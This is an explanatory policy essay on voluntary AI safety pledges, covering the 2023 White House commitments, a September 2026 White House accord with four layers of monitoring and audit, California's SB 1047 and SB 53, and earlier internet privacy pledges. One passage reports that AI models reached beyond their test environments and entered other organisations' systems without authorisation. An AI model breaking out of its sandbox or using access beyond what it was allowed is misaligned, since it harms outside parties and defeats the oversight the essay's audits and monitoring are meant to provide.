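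Whether laws have replaced the commitments may also depend on the signatory. SB 53 covers only developers of very large models, and Palantir doesn't seem to be one, so it could hardly claim that the law has replaced its promises. OpenAI or Google could make that claim more credibly, but only for some of the eight commitments. If each commitment expires separately, the case for expiry is strongest for the fifth, at least for large providers in California, followed by parts of the sixth. If the eight can only expire together, the whole pledge is still in effect, because there are no laws on bounties, societal research or society's greatest challenges.

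Despite the new laws, Anthropic has kept its voluntary policy for cases where its view of best practice "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". A company that instead treated the laws as releasing it from its commitments would face no legal obstacle, since the clause records only an intention.

The FRONTIER Act would make it easier to claim that the commitments had expired, because it would be a federal law on testing, incidents and public reports. But it would cover only parts of the first, second and sixth commitments. A company that closed its bounty programme after the Act passed would still be abandoning a commitment that no law had replaced.

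## The September 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of voluntary AI commitments at the White House. The document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but here it means AI in general. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

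### What led to the accord

The administration had tried a different voluntary arrangement in June. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Trump signed an executive order suggesting that companies give the government their latest models for a 30-day review before release. Crowell & Moring thought he was reacting to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order also provides for classified benchmarks, or secret tests of what models can do.

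The White House had still not published its framework for these reviews in September, when a group of organisations asked it to do so. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that Congress needed to see the framework while working on its own rules. Without the framework, outsiders couldn't tell which dangers officials looked for or what they would do about a model that worried them.

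Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that AI models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

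The government and the AI companies had partly swapped positions since 2023. Biden's officials had told the companies that AI would need new laws. In 2026 company leaders were asking for more government oversight and the president was resisting it, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). The accord added checks on the companies but did not add a law. It also gave the government a smaller role than the June order, under which officials examined the models themselves.

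### What the companies signed

The accord fits on one page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quote most of it. Its core is four "layers of controls and audits". Suppose a company is training a model to find security flaws in software, and tests it on a closed network. Under the accord:

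- The company monitors the model's abilities and behaviour, both in training and after release, and makes sure it doesn't break into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the monitoring.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

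The monitoring should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord covers training, which closes the gap in the 2023 testing promises that the summer's incidents exposed. A company now clearly falls short of its promises if its model breaks into someone else's computers during a test.

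### How it differs from the 2023 commitments

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models before major releases, with help from independent experts | Monitor models during training and deployment |
| Dangers listed | Weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, self-copying, bias | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, unintended access to technical systems |
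| Checks on whether the company keeps its word | None | Internal team, external auditor or evaluator, board committee |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings between companies |
| Security of model weights | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Promised | Not mentioned |
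| Public model reports | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Research on bias and other societal risks | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Deadline | Start immediately, with no date for finishing | None |
| Penalty | None | None |
| How long it lasts | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | No end date |

The accord leaves out six of the eight subjects in the 2023 commitments and treats the other two differently. But it doesn't release the companies from those commitments, which all six except xAI had signed. The omissions matter most for bug bounties and research on societal risks, which the new state and European laws don't cover either.

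The accord's commitments were firmer than those of 2023 in one respect. In 2023 the companies only "intended" their promises to last until regulations arrived. The accord's signatories stated that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. A company that wanted to fire its auditor would therefore have little basis for arguing that a new state law had released it from its commitment.

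The accord is much weaker on future legislation than the White House's introduction to the 2023 text, which called for new laws. The 2026 signatories agreed only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which does not commit them to supporting any particular bill. The comparison is slightly unfair to the accord, because the companies signed this statement, while the 2023 one came from the government alone.

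Eleven of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments did not sign the 2026 accord: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon and Microsoft are the most important non-signatories because both develop their own advanced models. The signatories wrote that "every company" is responsible for developing its technology safely, but they could not make promises for companies that did not sign.

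### What an auditor would check

The external audit is the accord's main advance on the 2023 commitments. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares it to the independent testing that banks and public companies undergo, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. It also points out that detailed government rules could quickly go out of date, whereas an auditor can examine whatever controls a company currently uses.

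But the accord sets no standard for the audits and does not specify who will conduct them or what they must test. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it does not create a common, government-appointed auditor. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit, as websites did when they bought privacy seals from TRUSTe.

The wording also limits what an auditor has to check. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company's control is to have an engineer read the model's activity logs every Friday. If the engineer does so, the control is operating as intended and the auditor can approve it, even though a model that breaks out of its test network on a Saturday would go unnoticed for almost a week. A good auditor would object to the schedule, but the accord doesn't require the company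 to hire such an auditor.

The accord also does not require anyone to publish the audit results. The auditor reports to the board committee, so customers and rival companies may never learn of a bad report. A company could fix only some of the problems the auditor found and keep the report private without breaking an explicit promise about disclosure. Even the data brokers' privacy code of 1997 required members to publish a summary of each annual review.

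The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill on frontier models, would treat auditors differently from the accord. According to WLRN, an under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Under the accord, nobody outside a company can order it to stop, but the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

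### How people received it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more guarded, saying that AI carried "very real risks" and that people were still discussing how to deal with them, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

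Critics mostly accepted the four layers but objected that nothing compels companies to adopt them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* called the safeguards sensible, but argued that a pledge worded with "believe" and "should" won't slow companies down until safety failures hurt them more than racing ahead helps them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concluded that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

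A hypothetical example illustrates the argument about costs. An auditor finds a fault that would take two months to fix, and the delay would cost the company $500 million in sales. If the company expects the fault to cost it only $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers, it has a financial reason to release the model anyway. The accord does not directly change either figure, but it might indirectly raise the expected cost of the fault, because an auditor's written warning would hurt the company's case in court if it ignored the warning and someone was harmed. The audits therefore have some value even without a penalty, provided the auditor is willing to put the warning in writing.

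The complaint about "believe" and "should" is a little too harsh, because the companies close by stating that they are committed to the controls. The stronger objection is that there is no consequence for breaking that commitment.

### The Senate bill blocked the same day

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would have made safety reviews mandatory. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

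The evidence for the exchange is Roll Call's report from the Capitol and the account Warner's office gave Belmore, which agree with each other. Neither is the official transcript in the Congressional Record, and the bill did not yet have a number to trace it by.

Calling the bill "blocked" can also overstate what happened. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. The Senate did not vote on the bill, so the outcome doesn't show whether a majority supported it.

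According to Roll Call, the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to:

- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release
- put safety plans in place
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security

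For a model due out on 1 March, the board would have had access by 15 January. The review Trump suggested in June would start about two weeks later, and only if the company agreed.

Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. The reasons Roll Call reported did not include the accord. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, mentioned the accord that day. Instead of committing to legislation after the White House meeting, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of review.

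Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor of Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for some of the largest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also argued that day for mandatory testing of models before deployment.

Cruz was working on another bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, they had been discussing a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable care and send in government auditors, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The plan would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. But the talks had stalled by the morning of the accord, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks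 stall out in Senate* (2026).

Readers of news coverage could confuse Warner's bill with another that failed in the same way on 16 September. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had asked for unanimous consent for that bill, which would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that the requirement could extend to medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

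### Progress by December 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with three other officials, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. One is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which was already investigating several AI companies. The force must consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

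The accord acquired its first deadlines on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed the dates from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing internal controls |
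| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, since whether a company has an auditor on January 1 is a yes-or-no question. If a company publicly claimed to have hired an auditor when it had not, the FTC could point to a specific false statement, though it would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers.

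Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will examine. An auditor could help to improve the standards in that month, but would then be judging its own work. The agreement on boards is the weakest because a company that only aims to hold a meeting can miss it without breaking the agreement.

CNA did not name an auditor, mention a plan to publish audit results, or describe a separate meeting at which the companies had begun to write shared standards. The six companies at the December meeting were the original signatories, with xAI appearing as SpaceX. Other companies may have joined after the original six, but the attendance does not show that Amazon or Microsoft had.

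Crowell & Moring warned that meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and noted that plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. Rivals in many industries agree on common tests, and agreeing on how to test models for dangerous abilities is no different. Agreeing to hold back models until all of them have passed may improve safety, but it is also an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell.

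## Whether the pledges took the place of legislation

Critics of the 2023 AI commitments feared that they would delay a law, as some people believe the internet pledges did. A pledge takes the place of a law only if all of the following are true:

- lawmakers could realistically have passed the law
- its opponents used the pledge as an argument against it
- the law failed at least partly because of that argument
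- the pledge delivered less than the law would have

The law's original prospects matter a great deal, because they limit how much blame the pledge can bear. In the notation used earlier, *p₀* is the chance of a law without the pledge and *p₁* is the chance with it. Suppose companies make a pledge that can only lower the chance of a law, and no law passes. The probability that the law would have passed without the pledge is then

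(*p₀* − *p₁*) / (1 − *p₁*).

If the pledge cut the law's chance of passing from 40% to 10%, as in the earlier example, and the law then failed, the probability that it failed because of the pledge is 0.3 / 0.9, or one in three. So the law would probably have failed anyway. If the law had only a 5% chance to begin with, that probability cannot exceed 5%, even if the pledge reduced the law's chance to zero.

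### Whether pledges reduce support for regulation

Experiments on environmental policy provide direct evidence that a pledge can weaken demand for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to programmes in which companies voluntarily restrain their own behaviour. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

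An experiment can separate the effect of a pledge from other differences between industries. Suppose researchers randomly assign voters to read one of two descriptions of a polluting industry, identical except that one adds a sentence about a voluntary cut in pollution. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of voters want a law after reading the version without that sentence and 50% want one after reading the version with it, the added sentence probably explains the ten-point gap.

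The result fits the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in which a firm deters campaigners by granting part of what they want. But people in that model give up because campaigning is expensive. That reason doesn't apply to a survey, which takes almost no effort to answer, so some participants presumably thought the companies had made a strict law less necessary.

The findings may not apply fully to technology. A factory's emissions are easier to measure than the quality of a company's red-teaming, so people may find a promise about AI less convincing, or may be unable to tell that it is weak. The pledges also differed in how much of the industry they covered. Companies that delivered nearly 90% of behavioral ads backed the Do Not Track promise in 2012, which is close to the condition that produced the strongest effect in the experiments. Only seven companies made the first AI pledge, though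 they included most of the leading American developers.

The White House also told the public in 2023 that AI would still need new laws. Hearing the pledges described that way might make people want a law more, because the announcement confirms that the danger is real. Public opinion is also only one influence on legislation, since members of Congress listen to lobbyists, party leaders and donors too.

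### The internet pledges of 2000 and 2012

| | Privacy codes, around 2000 | Do Not Track, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Prospects of a law | The FTC asked for one in May 2000, and a Senate committee was interested | The White House asked for one but took three years to publish a draft |
| Use of the pledge as an argument | In 1999 the FTC cited industry guidelines and seals when it advised against a law | The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) told the Senate its tools already met a bill's goals |
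| Evidence that the argument worked | The FTC held back its request for ten months | None from the senators who heard it |
| What the pledge delivered | 20% of sites in the FTC's broad sample addressed all four privacy practices, at least in part | A handful of third-party companies responded to the signal |

The argument that self-regulation displaced legislation is stronger for 2000, because the FTC relied on the industry's efforts when it advised Congress. But the agency reversed that advice while the codes were still in force, and Timothy Muris did not rely on them when he dropped the request for a law in 2001. The codes can therefore be blamed in part for the ten-month delay, but much less for what happened afterwards.

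In 2012 the advertisers openly argued that their pledge made legislation unnecessary, but there was less legislation for it to displace. Republicans controlled the House, and the administration had no bill of its own when it announced the pledge. Do Not Track failed badly, but its failure does not show that it prevented a privacy law from passing.

Nobody knows how well either law would have worked. The FTC's proposal would have required more than most sites were doing in 2000, but it might have produced more of the confusing notices that Muris complained about.

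### Congress and AI in 2023 and 2024

Congress was interested in regulating AI when the companies signed, but it was far from agreeing on a law. Between September and December 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. The guests at the opening forum included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI.

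The companies were therefore not telling the Senate that their July promises made regulation unnecessary. But raising a hand for "a role" committed them to very little, because that phrase could mean anything from requiring a licence for every large model to setting a government research budget.

In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap instead of a bill. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence, and left regulation largely to the Senate's committees. They also asked the committees to work out when the government should require the kind of pre-release tests that the companies had promised ten months earlier.

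Other senators had more definite plans. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for legislation under which an independent body would license advanced AI models. In November John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have required reports on high-impact AI systems and made developers of the riskiest ones certify that they met federal standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, but that Congress ended without a vote by the full Senate.

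Axios warned in July 2023 that opponents of tougher legislation could use the pledges as a reason to go slowly. The clearest example of the pledges being used against a bill comes from California.

### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 came much closer to becoming law than any of the federal proposals. The legislature passed it in August 2024, so it needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), an early version would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms and created a state body to oversee them. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, writes that the bill imposed a form of liability on developers to prevent harms such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

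On 21 August OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to oppose it. The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and it cited the voluntary commitments twice as evidence of federal progress, first listing them beside Executive Order 14110 and several international agreements, and later praising them for providing a framework for safety work across the industry.

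In that later passage, OpenAI incorrectly wrote that it had "signed on to" the executive order, which "included a series of voluntary commitments". Companies do not sign executive orders, and the companies had made their commitments three months before this one. The mistake makes the commitments sound like part of a presidential directive. OpenAI also wrote that the commitments "reinforced our existing practices", which supports the suspicion that signing required little change from the company.

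OpenAI said it supported federal regulation and named three bills it had endorsed, so it was not claiming that the commitments made every law unnecessary. As the company described them, one bill would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studied and tested AI models, while the others would widen access to research tools and improve AI education. None of these descriptions includes a requirement that developers test a model or publish the results. OpenAI thus used the commitments as part of an argument for leaving the subject to the federal government, which had not yet imposed the duties in SB 1047.

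Two days later, a coalition letter published by the trade group CCIA (2024) linked to the White House fact sheet on the commitments, next to a link to new Commerce Department guidance. This link was a much weaker use of the pledges than OpenAI's two passages.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 made many other arguments. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature, warned that they would duplicate federal efforts, and worried about small firms that use open-source models. The letter did not mention the White House commitments. NetChoice (2024), another trade group, called the harms "theoretical" and the compliance costs real. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that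 don't exist".

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also urged Newsom to veto the bill. According to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024), they wrote that methods for understanding and regulating AI were in their infancy and that the bill neglected immediate problems such as deepfakes. A letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, hosted by House Science Committee Democrats, cited existing federal work, including a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework is also voluntary, but it is separate from the White House pledge.

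### The same pledges as an argument for the law

Supporters of SB 1047 also cited the commitments, and more forcefully. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they told Newsom that developers had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. The main difference, they argued, was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their promises, and would hold them accountable if they were not.

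Compliance should be cheap for a company that already does what the bill requires. If it would be expensive for a company that signed the pledges, that company has promised less than it led people to believe. But a company can honestly intend to test its models and still object to a law that requires the tests, because the law adds paperwork, lawsuits and the risk that a court will read a vague duty strictly. Saunders and Kokotajlo's comparison also relies on the Seoul commitments, since the 2023 text did not require a company to publish a safety plan.

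Signing the pledge did not determine a company's position on SB 1047. Anthropic, another signatory, asked for changes to the bill and then concluded that it was probably beneficial on balance. According to Saunders and Kokotajlo, the company said the bill presented "a feasible compliance burden".

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision of his bill, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. This was nearly right, since OpenAI's objection to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks was about who should enforce the rules, not what developers should do.

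Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, he did not mention the White House commitments or any other company promise (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Critics make much the same complaint about voluntary pledges.

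Newsom also rejected the idea that no law was needed. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. But he wanted rules based on more evidence, and pointed to work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own administration. These softer government measures helped him argue for waiting, but that argument is not evidence that the 2023 pledges persuaded him. He may also have had reasons he did not state, since a governor swayed by the companies' lobbying would have little reason to say so in a veto message.

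Senator Wiener's office responded that the AI laboratories had made "admirable commitments", but that such promises were unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public". After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53. His office now presented the pledges as the basis of the bill, saying it "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that all companies would compete under the same rules. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

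The pledges may still have influenced how strict the law was. A legislature that starts from what companies already promise can pass a bill more easily, but it may also demand less than it otherwise would. SB 53 lets each large developer write the safety plan it must follow. The experts' report and the failure of SB 1047 also shaped the bill, so the pledges cannot fully explain that choice.

### Other explanations for the missing federal laws

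The history of privacy legislation suggests that pledges were not the main obstacle in Congress. By July 2022, Do Not Track had collapsed years earlier, and advertisers had no impressive new pledge to replace it. That month a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker, objected that the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had under state law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, considered its enforcement too weak, in part because it limited private lawsuits.

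Pledges may have helped stop a federal privacy law, even though Congress did not find it easier to pass one after they lost their credibility. A delay of only a year or two could have had a lasting effect if it pushed Congress past the time when agreement was easiest. In 2000 no state had a comprehensive privacy law, so Congress could have written a national one without taking anything away from Californians. By September 2023 twelve states had such laws, according to MediaPost's *Privacy Self-Regulation Not Working, FTC Consumer Protection Head Says*.

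Judging by its opponents' letters, the prospect of a federal law did more to hold back California's SB 1047 than the companies' voluntary commitments did. OpenAI told California to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government. Representative Zoe Lofgren welcomed Governor Newsom's veto of the bill for a similar reason, saying that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Congress passed no general AI law, however, and the administration's main binding measure, Executive Order 14110, lasted only 113 days after the veto. Federal lawmakers then spent much of the next two years arguing about whether to override state AI laws.

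Party divisions also made a federal law unlikely, since Republicans controlled the House in 2023 and 2024 while Democrats held the Senate. Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that California could not wait for Congress because congressional leaders had openly said they were unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. Wiener told the San Francisco Chronicle that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". People were still using floppy disks when the children's privacy act passed in 1998.

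The change of administration in 2001 then ended whatever momentum privacy legislation had. The change in 2025 did the same to AI legislation, replacing officials who had promised to seek it with officials who mostly opposed it.

Lobbying is harder to treat as a separate explanation, because a lobbyist who wants to stop a bill can warn about jobs, promise campaign support, or point to a pledge and say that the industry is already dealing with the problem. OpenAI's letter combined the pledges with warnings that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Most of its case did not depend on the two passages about the commitments.

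### The pledges on sexual images

On 12 September 2024 the White House announced a different set of commitments, on image-based sexual abuse, which covers intimate pictures shared without a person's consent, including fakes made with AI. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages, promised to source their data responsibly and guard it against such material. All except Common Crawl also promised to test their models for this misuse and, when appropriate, to remove nude images from training data.

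Eight months later, on 19 May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of someone without their consent. It gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and it put the FTC in charge of enforcing that duty. A pledge therefore does not always prevent a federal law on the same problem.

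The pledge probably did little to help the law pass, either. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced the bill in June 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July, six weeks before the pledge. The House later passed it by 409 votes to 2, and support that broad is unlikely to have depended on six organisations' promises about training data.

The pledge and the act also require different things. Suppose a student uses an AI tool to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and posts it on a social network. The pledge was meant to make the picture harder to create, while the act punishes the student and makes the network take the picture down. A company could not plausibly have told Congress that cleaner training data made the act redundant, so this case provides little evidence about pledges that address the same problem in the same way as a bill.

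Comparing the Take It Down Act with Thune and Klobuchar's broader AI bill helps in weighing the rival explanations. The committee approved both on the same day, under the same divided Congress, but the broader bill did not pass. One difference is that the companies had already made promises on much of what the broader bill covered. But the Take It Down Act also addressed harm to identifiable victims, placed no testing duties on AI developers, and did not require Congress to settle whether federal rules should replace state ones. These advantages seem enough to explain why it passed.

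### Disagreement over the comparison

Linda Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, saw the AI pledges as a return to a familiar mistake. She was a vice president at Mozilla, which had helped develop Do Not Track. She wrote that without penalties or a watchdog, the pledge was only a "handshake agreement" that companies were highly likely to break. She also objected that academics and civil society groups had too little part in shaping it, but she called the commitments a good, if small, first step. She mainly objected that they were weak, and she wanted binding rules to follow, so her argument does not depend on the pledges having already displaced a law.

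Samuel Levine, who led consumer protection at the FTC, put more emphasis on the lasting harm from inaction. In a speech at the National Advertising Division's 2023 conference, he traced current data practices to a decision 22 years earlier to support self-regulation on privacy. "One self-regulatory failure is begetting another," he said, according to MediaPost. Companies had collected personal data with few limits, and some were now using it to build AI systems.

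The date Levine gave appears to refer to Muris's change of course in 2001. Describing that change as a decision to support self-regulation simplifies it, but companies did continue to set most of the rules for the data they collected. In the reported remarks, Levine drew a general lesson for emerging technology and did not discuss the White House commitments.

BBB National Programs took the opposite view in August 2023. It said the commitments reaffirmed that self-regulation was "a viable solution" for a young and fast-changing industry. It also said the FTC and state authorities could enforce them as public representations. The organisation has an interest in the answer because it runs the National Advertising Division, which is also the best American evidence for its view. Its point about enforcement is correct in principle, but it helps little here because most of the eight commitments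 are vague.

BBB National Programs studied a sample of the responses that nearly 200 organisations submitted to a government consultation on AI accountability. It reported a consensus that self-regulation was preferable to government standards, but also broad support for a federal privacy law, so it was not arguing against all legislation. The two positions are compatible if Congress sets the basic duties and industry works out the technical details, as Rubinstein had proposed for privacy.

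In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford treats pledges as trials for later laws. Writing from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he compares them to airlines' early safety practices, which later became the basis for federal aviation rules. In his account, individual companies try out policies, groups of companies adopt the ones that work, and governments make them compulsory if too few companies follow them. This lets a legislature see which rules are practical before it imposes them on everyone.

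He adds that a widely adopted practice can have legal effects even without a new statute. If most developers test their models for help with cyberattacks and one company does not, a victim of such an attack could cite the other developers' testing as evidence that the company was negligent. A pledge could therefore strengthen a lawsuit against a company that never signed it.

The internet codes fit this account poorly. The advertising networks' code of 2000 mostly tested whether companies would keep their promises without outside checks. They did not, and no federal law followed. SB 53 fits better, because the legislature turned existing safety practices into legal duties. But Wildeford himself doubts that AI leaves enough time for this process, since a trial is useful only if its failures are small enough to learn from. SB 53 became law 26 months after the first seven companies signed the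 White House commitments. In that time, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and no American law required it to publish one.
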